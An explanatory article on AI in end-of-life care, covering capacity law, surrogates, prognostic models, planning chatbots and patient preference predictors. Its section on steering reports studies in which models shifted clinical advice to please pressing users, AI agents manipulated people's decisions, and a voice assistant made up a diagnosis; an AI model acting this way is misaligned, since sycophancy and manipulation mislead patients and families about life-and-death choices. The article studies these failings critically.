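# AI assistance in end-of-life medical decisions

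## How end-of-life decisions are made and where AI is used in them

End-of-life medical decisions are choices about whether to start, continue or stop treatment for someone who may soon die. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, says in *Treatment and care towards the end of life* that a patient is approaching the end of life when death is likely within 12 months, whether from a slow incurable disease or a sudden catastrophe. The hardest decisions concern life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation, dialysis or resuscitation, without which doctors expect the patient to die. Some hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in these decisions, mostly to estimate which patients are likely to die soon. Researchers have proposed many other uses, including software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

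In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman's heart stops at home. Paramedics restart it, but her brain has gone without oxygen, and five days later she is still unconscious in intensive care, on a ventilator. She never wrote down her wishes or named anyone to decide for her. Her husband wants the doctors to continue treatment, but her daughter is sure her mother would have refused it and wants them to stop.

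### Who decides, and by what standard

Clinicians first assess whether a patient has capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a medical decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. They need to retain the information only briefly and can communicate by any means. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so a patient can lack it for one decision and have it for another, or lose it and later regain it.

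A UK doctor must presume that every adult has the capacity to make decisions about their treatment until the doctor has grounds to conclude otherwise. Patients with capacity make their own decisions, and may refuse a treatment for a reason that seems irrational to the doctor, or for no reason. However, they cannot compel a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor thinks is clinically inappropriate.

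The woman on the ventilator plainly lacks capacity, so her doctors next look for an advance directive, which is a person's recorded instructions, or choice of decision-maker, for a time when they lack capacity. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes an ethics code for US doctors, and the AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) counts oral statements as well as formal legal documents. Directives usually come from advance care planning, the conversations and records through which a person prepares for future medical decisions. The AMA's *Advance Care Planning* (2022) recommends such planning for everyone, regardless of age or health.

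How useful an advance directive is depends on its author's foresight. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023, a model law for US states to adopt, includes an optional form. In comments to the text, its drafters worry that people too often leave detailed instructions that are badly informed or that they later outgrow. The form therefore lets people state priorities as well as instructions. For example, a person can mark how important it is to stay alive as long as possible even with substantial mental limitations, and can give the chosen decision-maker permission to be flexible.

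When a patient lacks capacity and there is no directive to follow, doctors turn to a surrogate, who makes the decision or helps to make it. Under the AMA's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity*, doctors look first for someone the patient appointed and then for a family member or other intimate. The surrogate first applies substituted judgment, trying to make the choice the patient would have made, based on the patient's stated preferences, views about how life should be lived, and attitudes to sickness and suffering. If nobody knows those things or can reasonably infer them, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses the option that is best for the patient overall. For this standard, the AMA lists the pain the treatment would cause, its likely benefit, any impairment it would leave, and quality of life as the patient experiences it. Surrogates can misapply either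 standard, and Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes research in which surrogates' own values seemed to shape what they recommended for patients with dementia.

English law uses best interests as the only standard, but anyone applying it must consider the patient's past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and whatever else she would probably have taken into account. What she would have chosen is evidence of her best interests but does not settle the matter alone. Doctors must, however, follow a valid advance refusal that covers the situation.

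Who makes the final decision also depends on the country, and for the invented family this matters more than the wording of any standard. In England, neither the husband nor the daughter has authority to decide, because the woman appointed nobody. The senior doctor decides after consulting both of them, and the GMC warns doctors not to give relatives the impression that the decision is theirs. If the family and the team cannot agree, the doctor can involve an independent advocate, seek a second opinion or use a mediator, and may eventually need to go to court.

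Under the uniform act the husband decides, because a spouse ranks above an adult child. The act's majority-vote rule applies only among surrogates of equal rank, so the daughter has no vote. She can still influence the decision, because her father must follow his wife's wishes as far as he can reasonably learn them, and the daughter may be the best witness to them. If he is unwilling or unable to do that, the doctor may recognise the daughter, who is next in line, as the surrogate. Utah has adopted the model, and its rule for disagreements within a rank, the Utah Code's *Disagreement among default surrogates* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Other states use different lists, and a minority let the physician choose among possible surrogates.

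An AI system's estimate of this woman's wishes would therefore go to a doctor if she were in London and to her husband if she were in Salt Lake City. The doctor and the husband have different duties, know different things about her, and would probably react differently to a numerical estimate.

### Withholding, withdrawing, refusing and assisted dying

Withholding a treatment means not starting it, and withdrawing it means stopping it once it is under way. Refusal is the patient's own decision, made at the time or in advance, and it can lead doctors to withhold or withdraw treatment. In all of these cases, the usual view is that the underlying illness causes the death. Assisted dying differs because a clinician, at the patient's request, supplies or administers a drug in order to end life. This also makes it the hardest case for deciding how far AI may take part. Some countries treat assisted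 dying as a crime, and others regulate it as a medical service.

Many people find stopping a ventilator harder than never connecting it. The AMA's *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* acknowledges this emotional difference but holds that there is no ethical difference. There is also a practical reason to let doctors stop a treatment they have begun, because otherwise they would hesitate to try it on patients who might benefit. When the benefit is uncertain, the GMC tells doctors to start the treatment, see what it does, and tell the family from the beginning that the team will review it and may withdraw it. The woman's ventilator makes most sense as a trial of this kind, whose result is not yet known.

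UK doctors must start from a presumption in favour of prolonging life, but they do not have to prolong it regardless of the consequences for the patient. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone judging whether life-sustaining treatment is in a patient's best interests must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the patient's death. Families and doctors can still disagree about whether a treatment is futile, meaning that it cannot achieve a benefit worth pursuing.

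### Four places where AI can enter

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine scheduled two webinars, titled *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, for 5 and 8 October 2026. The programme covers tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care (care aimed at relieving pain and distress, at any stage of an illness), tools that interact with patients directly, and tools built into the clinical encounter. These categories reflect current activity fairly well. Two further uses, predicting a patient's wishes and acting on orders or devices, would come closer to the decision about the woman on the ventilator, but the programme does not single them out.

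The best count of existing work comes from Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. They searched six databases up to February 2026 and found 121 studies that applied machine learning, AI that learns patterns from data, to palliative and end-of-life care. Eighty had only built a model and tested it on data from the same source, and another 20 had tested one on outside data. Only 21 (17%) had reached prospective use or a clinical workflow. That figure is a poor guide to how many hospitals routinely use such software, because it includes both trials and ordinary deployment, and because hospitals can buy a model without publishing anything about it.

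**Prognosis.** A prognostic model estimates the probability of death or another outcome within a stated time. Developers typically train it on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Training links combinations of diagnoses, test results and hospital visits to death within that period, and the model uses these patterns to estimate each new patient's risk. This is the most mature of the four uses. Predicting death or survival was the main aim of 51 of the 121 studies, most often over six months or a year. Some hospitals have built these models into their systems and routinely use them to identify patients for a palliative care consultation or a conversation about their goals. Researchers have run randomised trials of prompts for both, but the effect on patients' care is still under study.

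A six-month risk of death would be of limited help to the husband and daughter, who want to know whether she will wake up, and in what condition. Only one of the 121 studies concerned cardiac arrest with brain injury from lack of oxygen, although the search terms centred on palliative care and would have missed much work from intensive care. Even an excellent forecast would not settle the decision, as Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, points out in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025). In her example, a survival chance below 5% can mean something different after a violent assault than after years of illness, when a patient may feel ready to stop.

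**Eliciting wishes in advance.** If someone had talked with this woman a year earlier, the family might have had her own words to go on. AI can help select which patients staff should talk to about their wishes, or it can take part in the conversation and the paperwork. The first use is further along. Zaidi and colleagues describe programmes in which a model's output prompted trained lay coaches to contact people with metastatic cancer, and advance care planning conversations increased. Only a handful of the studies use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly to search clinical notes for symptoms or for evidence that a conversation about goals took place.

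Tools that discuss dying with patients are at an earlier stage. One study in the review tested only whether it was feasible for a conversational agent to collect patients' reports of their quality of life. Doctors are experimenting with AI in these conversations, and some were due to present their work at *AI for Advance Care Planning* (2025), a July 2025 session for South Dakota's association of healthcare organisations (SDAHO). This suggests interest but isn't evidence of benefit. As of late 2026, the prompts seem to be established in some hospitals and on trial in others, while AI conversation partners seem to be experimental.

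**Predicting wishes.** A preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen, perhaps from what similar people say they want. One version, the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), would instead use a language model adapted to data by or about the individual, which for this woman might mean her emails and messages. The appeal is clear when the two people who know her best disagree, but this use is still a proposal. Zaidi and colleagues sorted the field into six areas, none of them devoted to preference prediction. The nearest thing they found was a framework for evaluating models that predict palliative care decisions in Alzheimer's disease. Their search did not target preference predictors, so experiments may well exist outside it, but nothing in the review points to use at the bedside. Brendel is hopeful about AI for prognosis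 but less optimistic about language models for judging capacity or working out what somebody would have wanted.

**Acting on orders or devices.** In the first three uses, a person reads the output and decides whether to act. A system can also act directly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients in sudden decline. The automated calls were associated with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths, but this does not establish that the alerts saved those lives. The evaluation does show that hospitals use such systems for more than advice in at least one setting.

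Summoning the team is a mild form of action because the team can look at the patient and decide to do nothing. Changing a ventilator's settings leaves less opportunity to reconsider, and carrying out an order to stop ventilation leaves none. Some simple automation already acts without anyone's approval; an implanted defibrillator, for example, delivers its shock by a programmed rule. An AI system that itself ended life-sustaining treatment would go further. Such a system is at most a proposal, and none appears among the uses that Zaidi and colleagues catalogue.

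If a hospital used all four kinds of system in this woman's care, it would have to respect her authority over her own treatment, even though other people must now work out what she would want. Staff would have to be able to override, switch off or replace the software without harming her, which is harder if it adjusts the ventilator than if it only calculates a risk score. Before using each system in her care, the hospital would also need evidence that it was safe for that purpose, in that unit, with patients like her.

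## Patients who can still decide

Patients with capacity have the authority to accept or refuse treatment for their own reasons, medical or not. This is called present autonomy. A year before her heart stopped, the woman on the ventilator could have used it to decide whether she would ever want one. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to try out an AI agent for advance care planning. One of them, a widowed mother, wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in most of the scenarios, even though she thought it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A system that treated her answer as a misunderstanding of the odds would have overlooked that reason.

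### What this authority asks of a system

A patient can't judge how much to trust an answer if she doesn't know where it came from. Staff should therefore tell her that she is talking to software, who runs it and who will read what she says. One participant in Singapore said that trust depended on who owned the agent, and another worried about hackers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Directional AI Advice* that a California law of October 2025 bars AI developers and operators from implying, through words or design, that a licensed professional is providing the care. A chatbot can comply with that law without telling a patient where her answers go. She must also be able to refuse the AI, and a member of staff must be free to have the conversation with her instead.

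Uncertainty is hard to convey to patients. One participant suggested that the agent replace its yes or no with something like "60% yes". A patient could read that figure as the chance that CPR would work, the share of similar people who would choose it, or the software's confidence that it had understood her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes a resuscitation algorithm that reports what percentage of people like the patient would choose CPR, provided the chance of surviving to leave hospital was above 30%. Such output needs to state plainly what each number measures. Patients also need to be told what nobody knows. Participants wanted to know how much they would suffer and whether their family could afford the care, and Sim and colleagues concluded that people expected AI to supply facts that may be unknowable.

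Some patients do not want to be told when they are likely to die, and an assistant that volunteers this can't take it back. The simplest safeguard is a ban like the one in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, where Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) prohibited their voice assistant from making any statement about prognosis, diagnosis or treatment and had it refer medical questions to clinicians. The planning website in *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) instead asks users whether they would want to know what illness they have, and why. Asking is probably better, because a ban also gets in the way of patients who do want to know. Under either approach, patients can still learn facts relevant to their decisions, such as that CPR often fails, without hearing how long they themselves are likely to live.

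Patients may change their minds after recording their preferences. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease in which more than a third changed their preferences about CPR or ventilation at least once within a year. Nine of 15 people in Singapore revised at least one of their stated priorities within a single workshop. A planning system should make revision easy, show clearly which version is current, and ask again when the patient's health or family circumstances change.

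### From a conversation to a record

Hsu and colleagues began their work on PreCare, a planning website they built in Taiwan, by shadowing five group consultations in which 18 patients signed directives with help from physicians, nurses and social workers. They also interviewed six of the professionals. They then watched 14 people use an ordinary planning website without AI. These users complained that nothing they typed had any effect. One noted that a person could write that quality of life mattered most, then choose aggressive resuscitation, and the site would not flag the contradiction.

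The finished site has three assistants, each using a language model. The first interviews the user about her values, asking one question at a time about what she enjoys, what she fears about illness, and what it was like to lose someone. The software scores each reply for relevance, appropriateness and content, and asks a follow-up question if the score is low. The second assistant offers answers to 33 common questions about medical facts. When a user types her own question, the software looks up relevant passages in a database that four physicians had checked, and the model answers from them.

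The third assistant goes through the consequences of each option with her before she decides. It covers benefits and side effects, quality of life, cost, the work for carers, long-term effects and other people's stories. She then records her choices for the conditions specified in Taiwanese law, such as irreversible coma and severe dementia, and leaves with an advance directive and a summary of the conversation.

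Twelve people tested the site's usability and gave it an average of 80.6 out of 100 on a standard scale, which counts as excellent. Another 12 used the site both with and without the assistants, and wrote an average of 358 words with them and 88 without. Eleven of the 12 preferred the version with the assistants. The group also rated that version better for exploring their values, for knowledge and for confidence in their decisions.

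These ratings only describe users' experience, though. Hsu and colleagues did not test what people had learned or check later whether they stood by their choices, and the 38 end-users across the three studies did not include people close to death. Some of the complaints are as informative as the average ratings. One person said that chatting made them want to reply quickly, which left less time to think. Another never used the skip button because it felt wrong not to respond after the website had answered.

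Rahman and colleagues tested a voice assistant at the bedsides of 55 older patients in a North American emergency department, all with capacity to consent. They had about five minutes for each conversation, compared with up to an hour for those users. The assistant asks five questions, starting with what a good day looks like and ending with what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine patients finished the conversation. Patients rated how well the assistant heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant.

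The assistant once made up a diagnostic statement despite the ban. When some seriously ill patients began to cry, it responded with phrases such as "I completely understand", which clinicians learn to avoid. The researchers traced the made-up diagnosis to a fault in how the software handled its short-term memory, and saw no more technical failures after they fixed it. Their study had no comparison group. It measured whether patients found the conversation acceptable, but did not track whether what they said reached the medical record or affected their care.

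The Singapore agent goes further and recommends a decision. Participants first told it what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from care, and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness while the family disagrees. In each, they chose for or against CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback shaped the next round.

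Sim and colleagues report that the agent agreed with people on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). In nine of those, the person had first chosen the opposite and then endorsed the agent's recommendation. The agent matched the original choice in only 56 cases (75%). A fixed rule of choosing CPR for everyone in the two scenarios with the better outlook, and declining it in the other three, would have matched 53. That rule was devised with hindsight, but the small difference leaves little evidence that the agent had learned much about individual people. The scenarios were also simplified, and Sim and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the agent as personalised may have increased people's trust in it.

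### Where help becomes steering

The nine participants who reversed their decisions may have reconsidered or simply given in. One said that the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, but that doesn't settle the question, because good counsellors and good salesmen both do this. A workable test is whether the patient's answer depends on something she would accept as a reason, such as the success rate of CPR, rather than on something like the position of a button. If her answer changes when the presentation changes but the facts stay the same, the presentation has steered her.

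An assistant that writes its own list of options could influence which one a patient chooses. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) found that language models given opioid-prescribing cases changed their decisions when a middle option was added, although the clinical facts were identical. The experiment tested models rather than patients, and it varied which options existed, not their order. Offering only yes or no can also influence the choice. One participant in Singapore wanted to attach conditions to both answers and could not. Developers can easily check for order effects by shuffling the options between users and comparing what they choose.

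A default answer carries more risk, because a patient can accept it by doing nothing. Funer and Hempeler suggest showing a patient a preference predictor's guess while she still has capacity, so that she can accept or change it. This might help someone who doesn't know where to start. But the nine reversals suggest that some people would accept a guess that contradicts their own first answer. Having the patient choose first, as Sim and colleagues did, is safer. If that first choice is stored, a clinician can see whether it later changed and ask why.

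Defaults can also be built into the model. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes labels that would disclose a clinical AI system's default values, including how it weighs quality of life. A single label might not be enough, because a model's defaults may vary with the patient. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), GPT-4o, which both PreCare and the Singapore agent used, gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions designed to expose bias. It showed bias across ethnicity, age and diagnosis, including on questions about advance care planning and preferred place of death.

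One PreCare user would probably have accepted every treatment on the form, but refused them all after learning from the site that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. That failure rate may be a reason to refuse CPR, but it is no reason to refuse the form's other treatments, such as antibiotics for severe infection. A careful assistant would have asked about each treatment separately.

Leaving out information can also steer a patient's decision. A participant in Singapore wanted the agent to describe the suffering, because otherwise she would assume she would return to normal and say yes to treatment. A fair description covers good and bad outcomes in similar detail and includes how often each occurs.

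An assistant can also steer decisions by agreeing with whatever the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) used 450 simulated cases in elder care, paediatrics and veterinary medicine, in which a user pressed for a clinically worse option over up to five turns. Among cases that GPT-5.6 Sol had initially answered well, its advice became inappropriate in 33.9% under this pressure, compared with 3.9% when the user asked neutral follow-up questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 70.2% and 19.3%. In matched elder-care cases, inappropriate advice rose by about as much when the patient wanted the worse option (35.4 percentage points) as when an adult child did (33.4). Another model judged the answers. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also found that pressure made advice worse, but by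 17 to 20 points, compared with the 47 found by the model judge.

That benchmark is based on the assumption that a better answer exists, and in end-of-life planning a patient with capacity may refuse it. An assistant can properly record her refusal, but it shouldn't change its account of the facts to suit her or record a passing remark as a settled wish. One participant in Singapore found the agent "very agreeable" and wished it had been more critical and helped him break the scenarios down.

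Chatbots that tend to agree with their users may do less harm than most people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of mostly economic decisions, some with a chatbot and some without. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it still gave them useful information. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not reverse it. The result may not carry over fully to end-of-life planning, because the effect was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly, and many older patients will be new to chatbots.

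The strongest evidence that a chatbot's slant can affect the care patients receive comes from a Chinese hospital. Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, Chen and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment. It attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, but the share of patients receiving a prescription still fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share of visits with a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Chen and colleagues think the slant reflects developers' caution about legal liability, and they can't say whether patients were better off. A planning assistant could acquire an unintended slant in the same way, perhaps towards calling an ambulance whatever the patient has said.

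Asking users whether they felt pressured will miss much of an AI's influence on them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with neutral or manipulative AI agents. In one comparison, 13% of those with a manipulative agent reported signs of influence, as did 29% of those whose agent also had a set of manipulation strategies. A PreCare user's praise for its "gentle and neutral" language is therefore weak evidence that the site was neutral. Developers would learn more by comparing the choices of people who saw different versions of the site.

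### Recording choices or inferring them

Funer and Hempeler argue that helping people to record real choices should take priority even if software could one day infer a patient's wishes from her records and messages. One reason is that a directive shows directly what the patient decided, whereas a prediction, however accurate on average, is an inference about what she would probably prefer.

Their other reason, taken from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that a directive is an act as well as evidence of what the patient wants. By making it, she authorises others to treat her in a certain way, much as she disposes of her property by signing a will. Correctly guessing who she would have left her house to does not transfer the house. This second argument is stronger because it would hold even if predictors never made mistakes.

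Many people never complete an advance directive. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2017 study which found that only about one in three US adults had done so, and they acknowledge that efforts to increase advance care planning have had mixed results. Many existing directives are also too vague for the decision at hand. Funer and Hempeler therefore accept a role for tools that predict patients' preferences when there is no explicit guidance, and they disagree with enthusiasts mainly about where money and attention should go. They think digital tools could save clinicians' time, prompt them to start the conversation and put medical language into plainer words, but concede that technology alone won't remove the taboo around death. They also cite a plausible but conjectural suggestion that making a predictor accurate enough could take more work than getting more people to write directives.

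Some people would also rather leave the choice to someone else. In *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) plan to pilot a chatbot with the families of nursing home residents in Hong Kong. They note that older adults in Chinese culture commonly delegate these decisions to their adult children. A parent who means to delegate is exercising autonomy, and a planning tool should be able to record that choice, but it has to ask the parent. In the simulations by Mishra and colleagues, when a relative pressed for the worse option, the models raised the patient's own preferences in only 17.5% of the final answers that were still appropriate and in 12.6% of the first inappropriate ones.

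### When the record does not match the wish

A recorded choice protects a patient only if the record is accurate and somebody acts on it. Sviri and colleagues report a multicentre study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. This is one study, and a mismatched order does not always lead to unwanted treatment. A separate study of patients aged 80 or older in 24 Canadian intensive care units found that having an advance directive did little to limit life-sustaining treatment. This is a problem for Funer and Hempeler, because persuading more people to complete directives will achieve little if hospitals keep treating patients as they do now.

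The mismatch can begin with the patient. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about someone who said nothing during a consultation and then chose every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions until it emerged that the patient wanted to die with dignity and needed to sign a new directive. In other cases the doctor misunderstands the patient, or the patient changes her mind after the doctor has written the order. Families also make mistakes. One man in Singapore recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he panicked in her final hours and told the doctor the wrong thing.

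Software could catch some of these errors. Funer and Hempeler suggest that planning tools highlight contradictions within a directive, and a hospital could extend the idea to the whole record. Language models can already search clinical notes for conversations about goals. A system could compare what the patient said in those conversations with her current orders and alert her doctor when the two conflict. The alert should show her words and their date so that the doctor can check the software's interpretation.

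The software should not change a patient's treatment order on its own, because it can't reliably distinguish an outdated order from a change of mind or a badly written note. While the patient has capacity, the doctor can ask her. A false alarm then leads only to a short conversation, whereas a wrong correction that nobody notices could deny her treatment she wanted or impose treatment she had refused.

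The search would be worth running even for the woman on the ventilator. She never wrote down her wishes, but a nurse or family doctor may have noted something she said about them. Her husband and daughter may never have seen that note.

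## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have chosen

If a search of the woman's records finds nothing she said about life support, someone has to infer what she would have wanted. Her husband and daughter are already doing this from memory, and they disagree. A preference predictor would use data instead, either about people who resemble her or about her alone. Its supporters argue that relatives often guess wrong, and that software only has to do somewhat better to be useful.

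### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who can still answer. Each person reads hypothetical scenarios and accepts or refuses a treatment, while a relative independently predicts the answers. One scenario describes a stroke that has left the person in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 such studies. It covered 151 scenarios, most of them about life-sustaining treatment, and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

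Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about cognitive impairment, found a similar median accuracy of 71%. However, two small studies in that review linked better predictions to hearing the patient talk about their preferences or values, so it is uncertain how much such conversations help.

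Percentages like these can overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes, because when nearly all patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* compared the answers of 200 patients and their surrogates in four stroke scenarios. The surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused. Giving everybody the majority's answer would also have beaten the surrogates in the next two scenarios.

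Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In the stroke study it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, even though surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated. This is compatible with the much better-sounding figure of 68% if enough patients choose alike, because agreement by chance would then also be high.

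Surrogates' own values may explain some of their errors. In research described in Psychiatric News, nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, once with dementia and once without. They favoured life-sustaining treatment 39.8% of the time when the patient had normal cognition and 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when the patient had an advance directive requesting treatment, dementia reduced support by 18.6 percentage points. People who would want such treatment themselves were also more likely to choose it for the patient. However, the respondents were judging fictional strangers and weren't told the chance of survival, so someone deciding for a spouse might choose differently.

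Some surrogates aren't trying to predict the patient's choice, so a tool that predicts it would not correct their approach. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler published the first formal design for a preference predictor in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would start with a large survey. Participants would give their age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics, describe their health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and say which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. Researchers would then fit a statistical model of how the choices vary with the characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her details, and the model would return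 the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

For the woman on the ventilator, such a model might give her family an estimate that 65% (an invented figure) of married women of her age, education and religion would refuse long-term ventilation after a severe brain injury. The estimate would be misleading if she were unusual for her group. It would be most reliable for situations the survey had covered, which may not include the fifth day after a cardiac arrest, when nobody yet knows how far the patient will recover.

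Rid and Wendler suggested using the result as an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The same 65% would matter far more as a strong default than as an aid to discussion. Surrogates seem to prefer the discussion aid. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

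A second design replaces the survey with existing data. In 2018 Lamanna and Byrne proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would search health records and social media activity to estimate how likely a patient would be to consent to a treatment. This saves the cost of a survey and uses data from real patients. But health records show what doctors ordered, and Sviri and colleagues report that this often differs from what the patient wanted. A model trained on those orders could end up predicting how hospitals treat similar patients rather than what the patient would have chosen.

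### The Swiss study and the Harborview project

Georg Starke, a doctor and ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, and his colleagues ran the first working test. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They trained models to predict only whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

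The researchers built three models for three situations. The simplest used only demographic data. A clinical model used information that hospitals are likely to have in electronic records, and a personalised model added richer information about the individual's preferences. They tested the models with five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the participants into five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been the test group.

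All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' own partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, which Starke and colleagues describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. The result matters because people had debated such predictors for over a decade without showing that anyone could build one. However, the best accuracy is less than three points above the 68% from the earlier review, and the studies behind that figure used different scenarios.

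The abstract doesn't report the partners' accuracy or the share of participants who wanted CPR, and the best model's 70.6% accuracy is hard to judge without that share. In a separate analysis of the same Swiss survey, *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found that 65.2% of 1,469 respondents aged 58 or over wanted to be resuscitated. If the proportion was similar among Starke's participants, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than the best model. The model would still have beaten the partners, but the partners might have been more accurate if they had answered "yes" every time.

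Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to leave hospital after CPR performed outside a hospital, and that people who overestimated this chance were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on these answers would learn to predict choices based partly on a mistake. It could correctly predict what a person said she wanted even if she would have chosen differently with better information.

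Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad hopes to test models that predict patients' choices at Harborview Medical Center, a public hospital in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide* (Belanger, 2025), his models use data that the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier medical choices and demographics. He would first run them on past cases. Later versions might add recorded conversations with doctors, which patients would have to approve, and messages supplied by relatives.

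As of October 2025 the project was still in its conceptual phase, and Ahmad had enrolled no patients. He hoped to test the models at several University of Washington sites over the following five years, and thought that use in patient care could be more than a decade away. He aims for a system that predicts preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. That would roughly match surrogates' accuracy, but on a question like the Swiss one it would be barely more accurate than always answering "yes".

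### What 70% accuracy is worth

Accuracy alone is a limited measure of how well a model predicts patients' choices. Suppose that 1,000 patients have lost capacity, and 600 of them would want resuscitation. Always guessing "yes" is right 60% of the time, so a model with 70% accuracy adds ten percentage points. The two hypothetical models in the table are both right about 700 patients, but model A mostly errs towards resuscitation, while model B errs more often towards withholding it.

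| Rule | Correct predictions | Wanted resuscitation, would not get it | Did not want resuscitation, would get it | Total harm if the first error counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Model A | 700 | 60 | 240 | 540 |
| Model B | 700 | 180 | 120 | 1,020 |

If both errors are equally bad, each model causes less harm than always guessing "yes" (300 versus 400). If denying resuscitation to someone who would have wanted it is five times as bad as giving it to someone who would have refused, both models cause more harm than always guessing "yes", and model B causes more than twice as much. Model A causes less harm than always guessing "yes" only if wrongly denying resuscitation is less than about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly giving it.

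The comparison is realistic because doctors already follow something like the simple rule. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that when her team doesn't know a patient's wishes in an emergency, it provides CPR until it reaches a surrogate or judges that CPR is no longer indicated. A predictor therefore has to improve on that practice as well as on the surrogate's guess.

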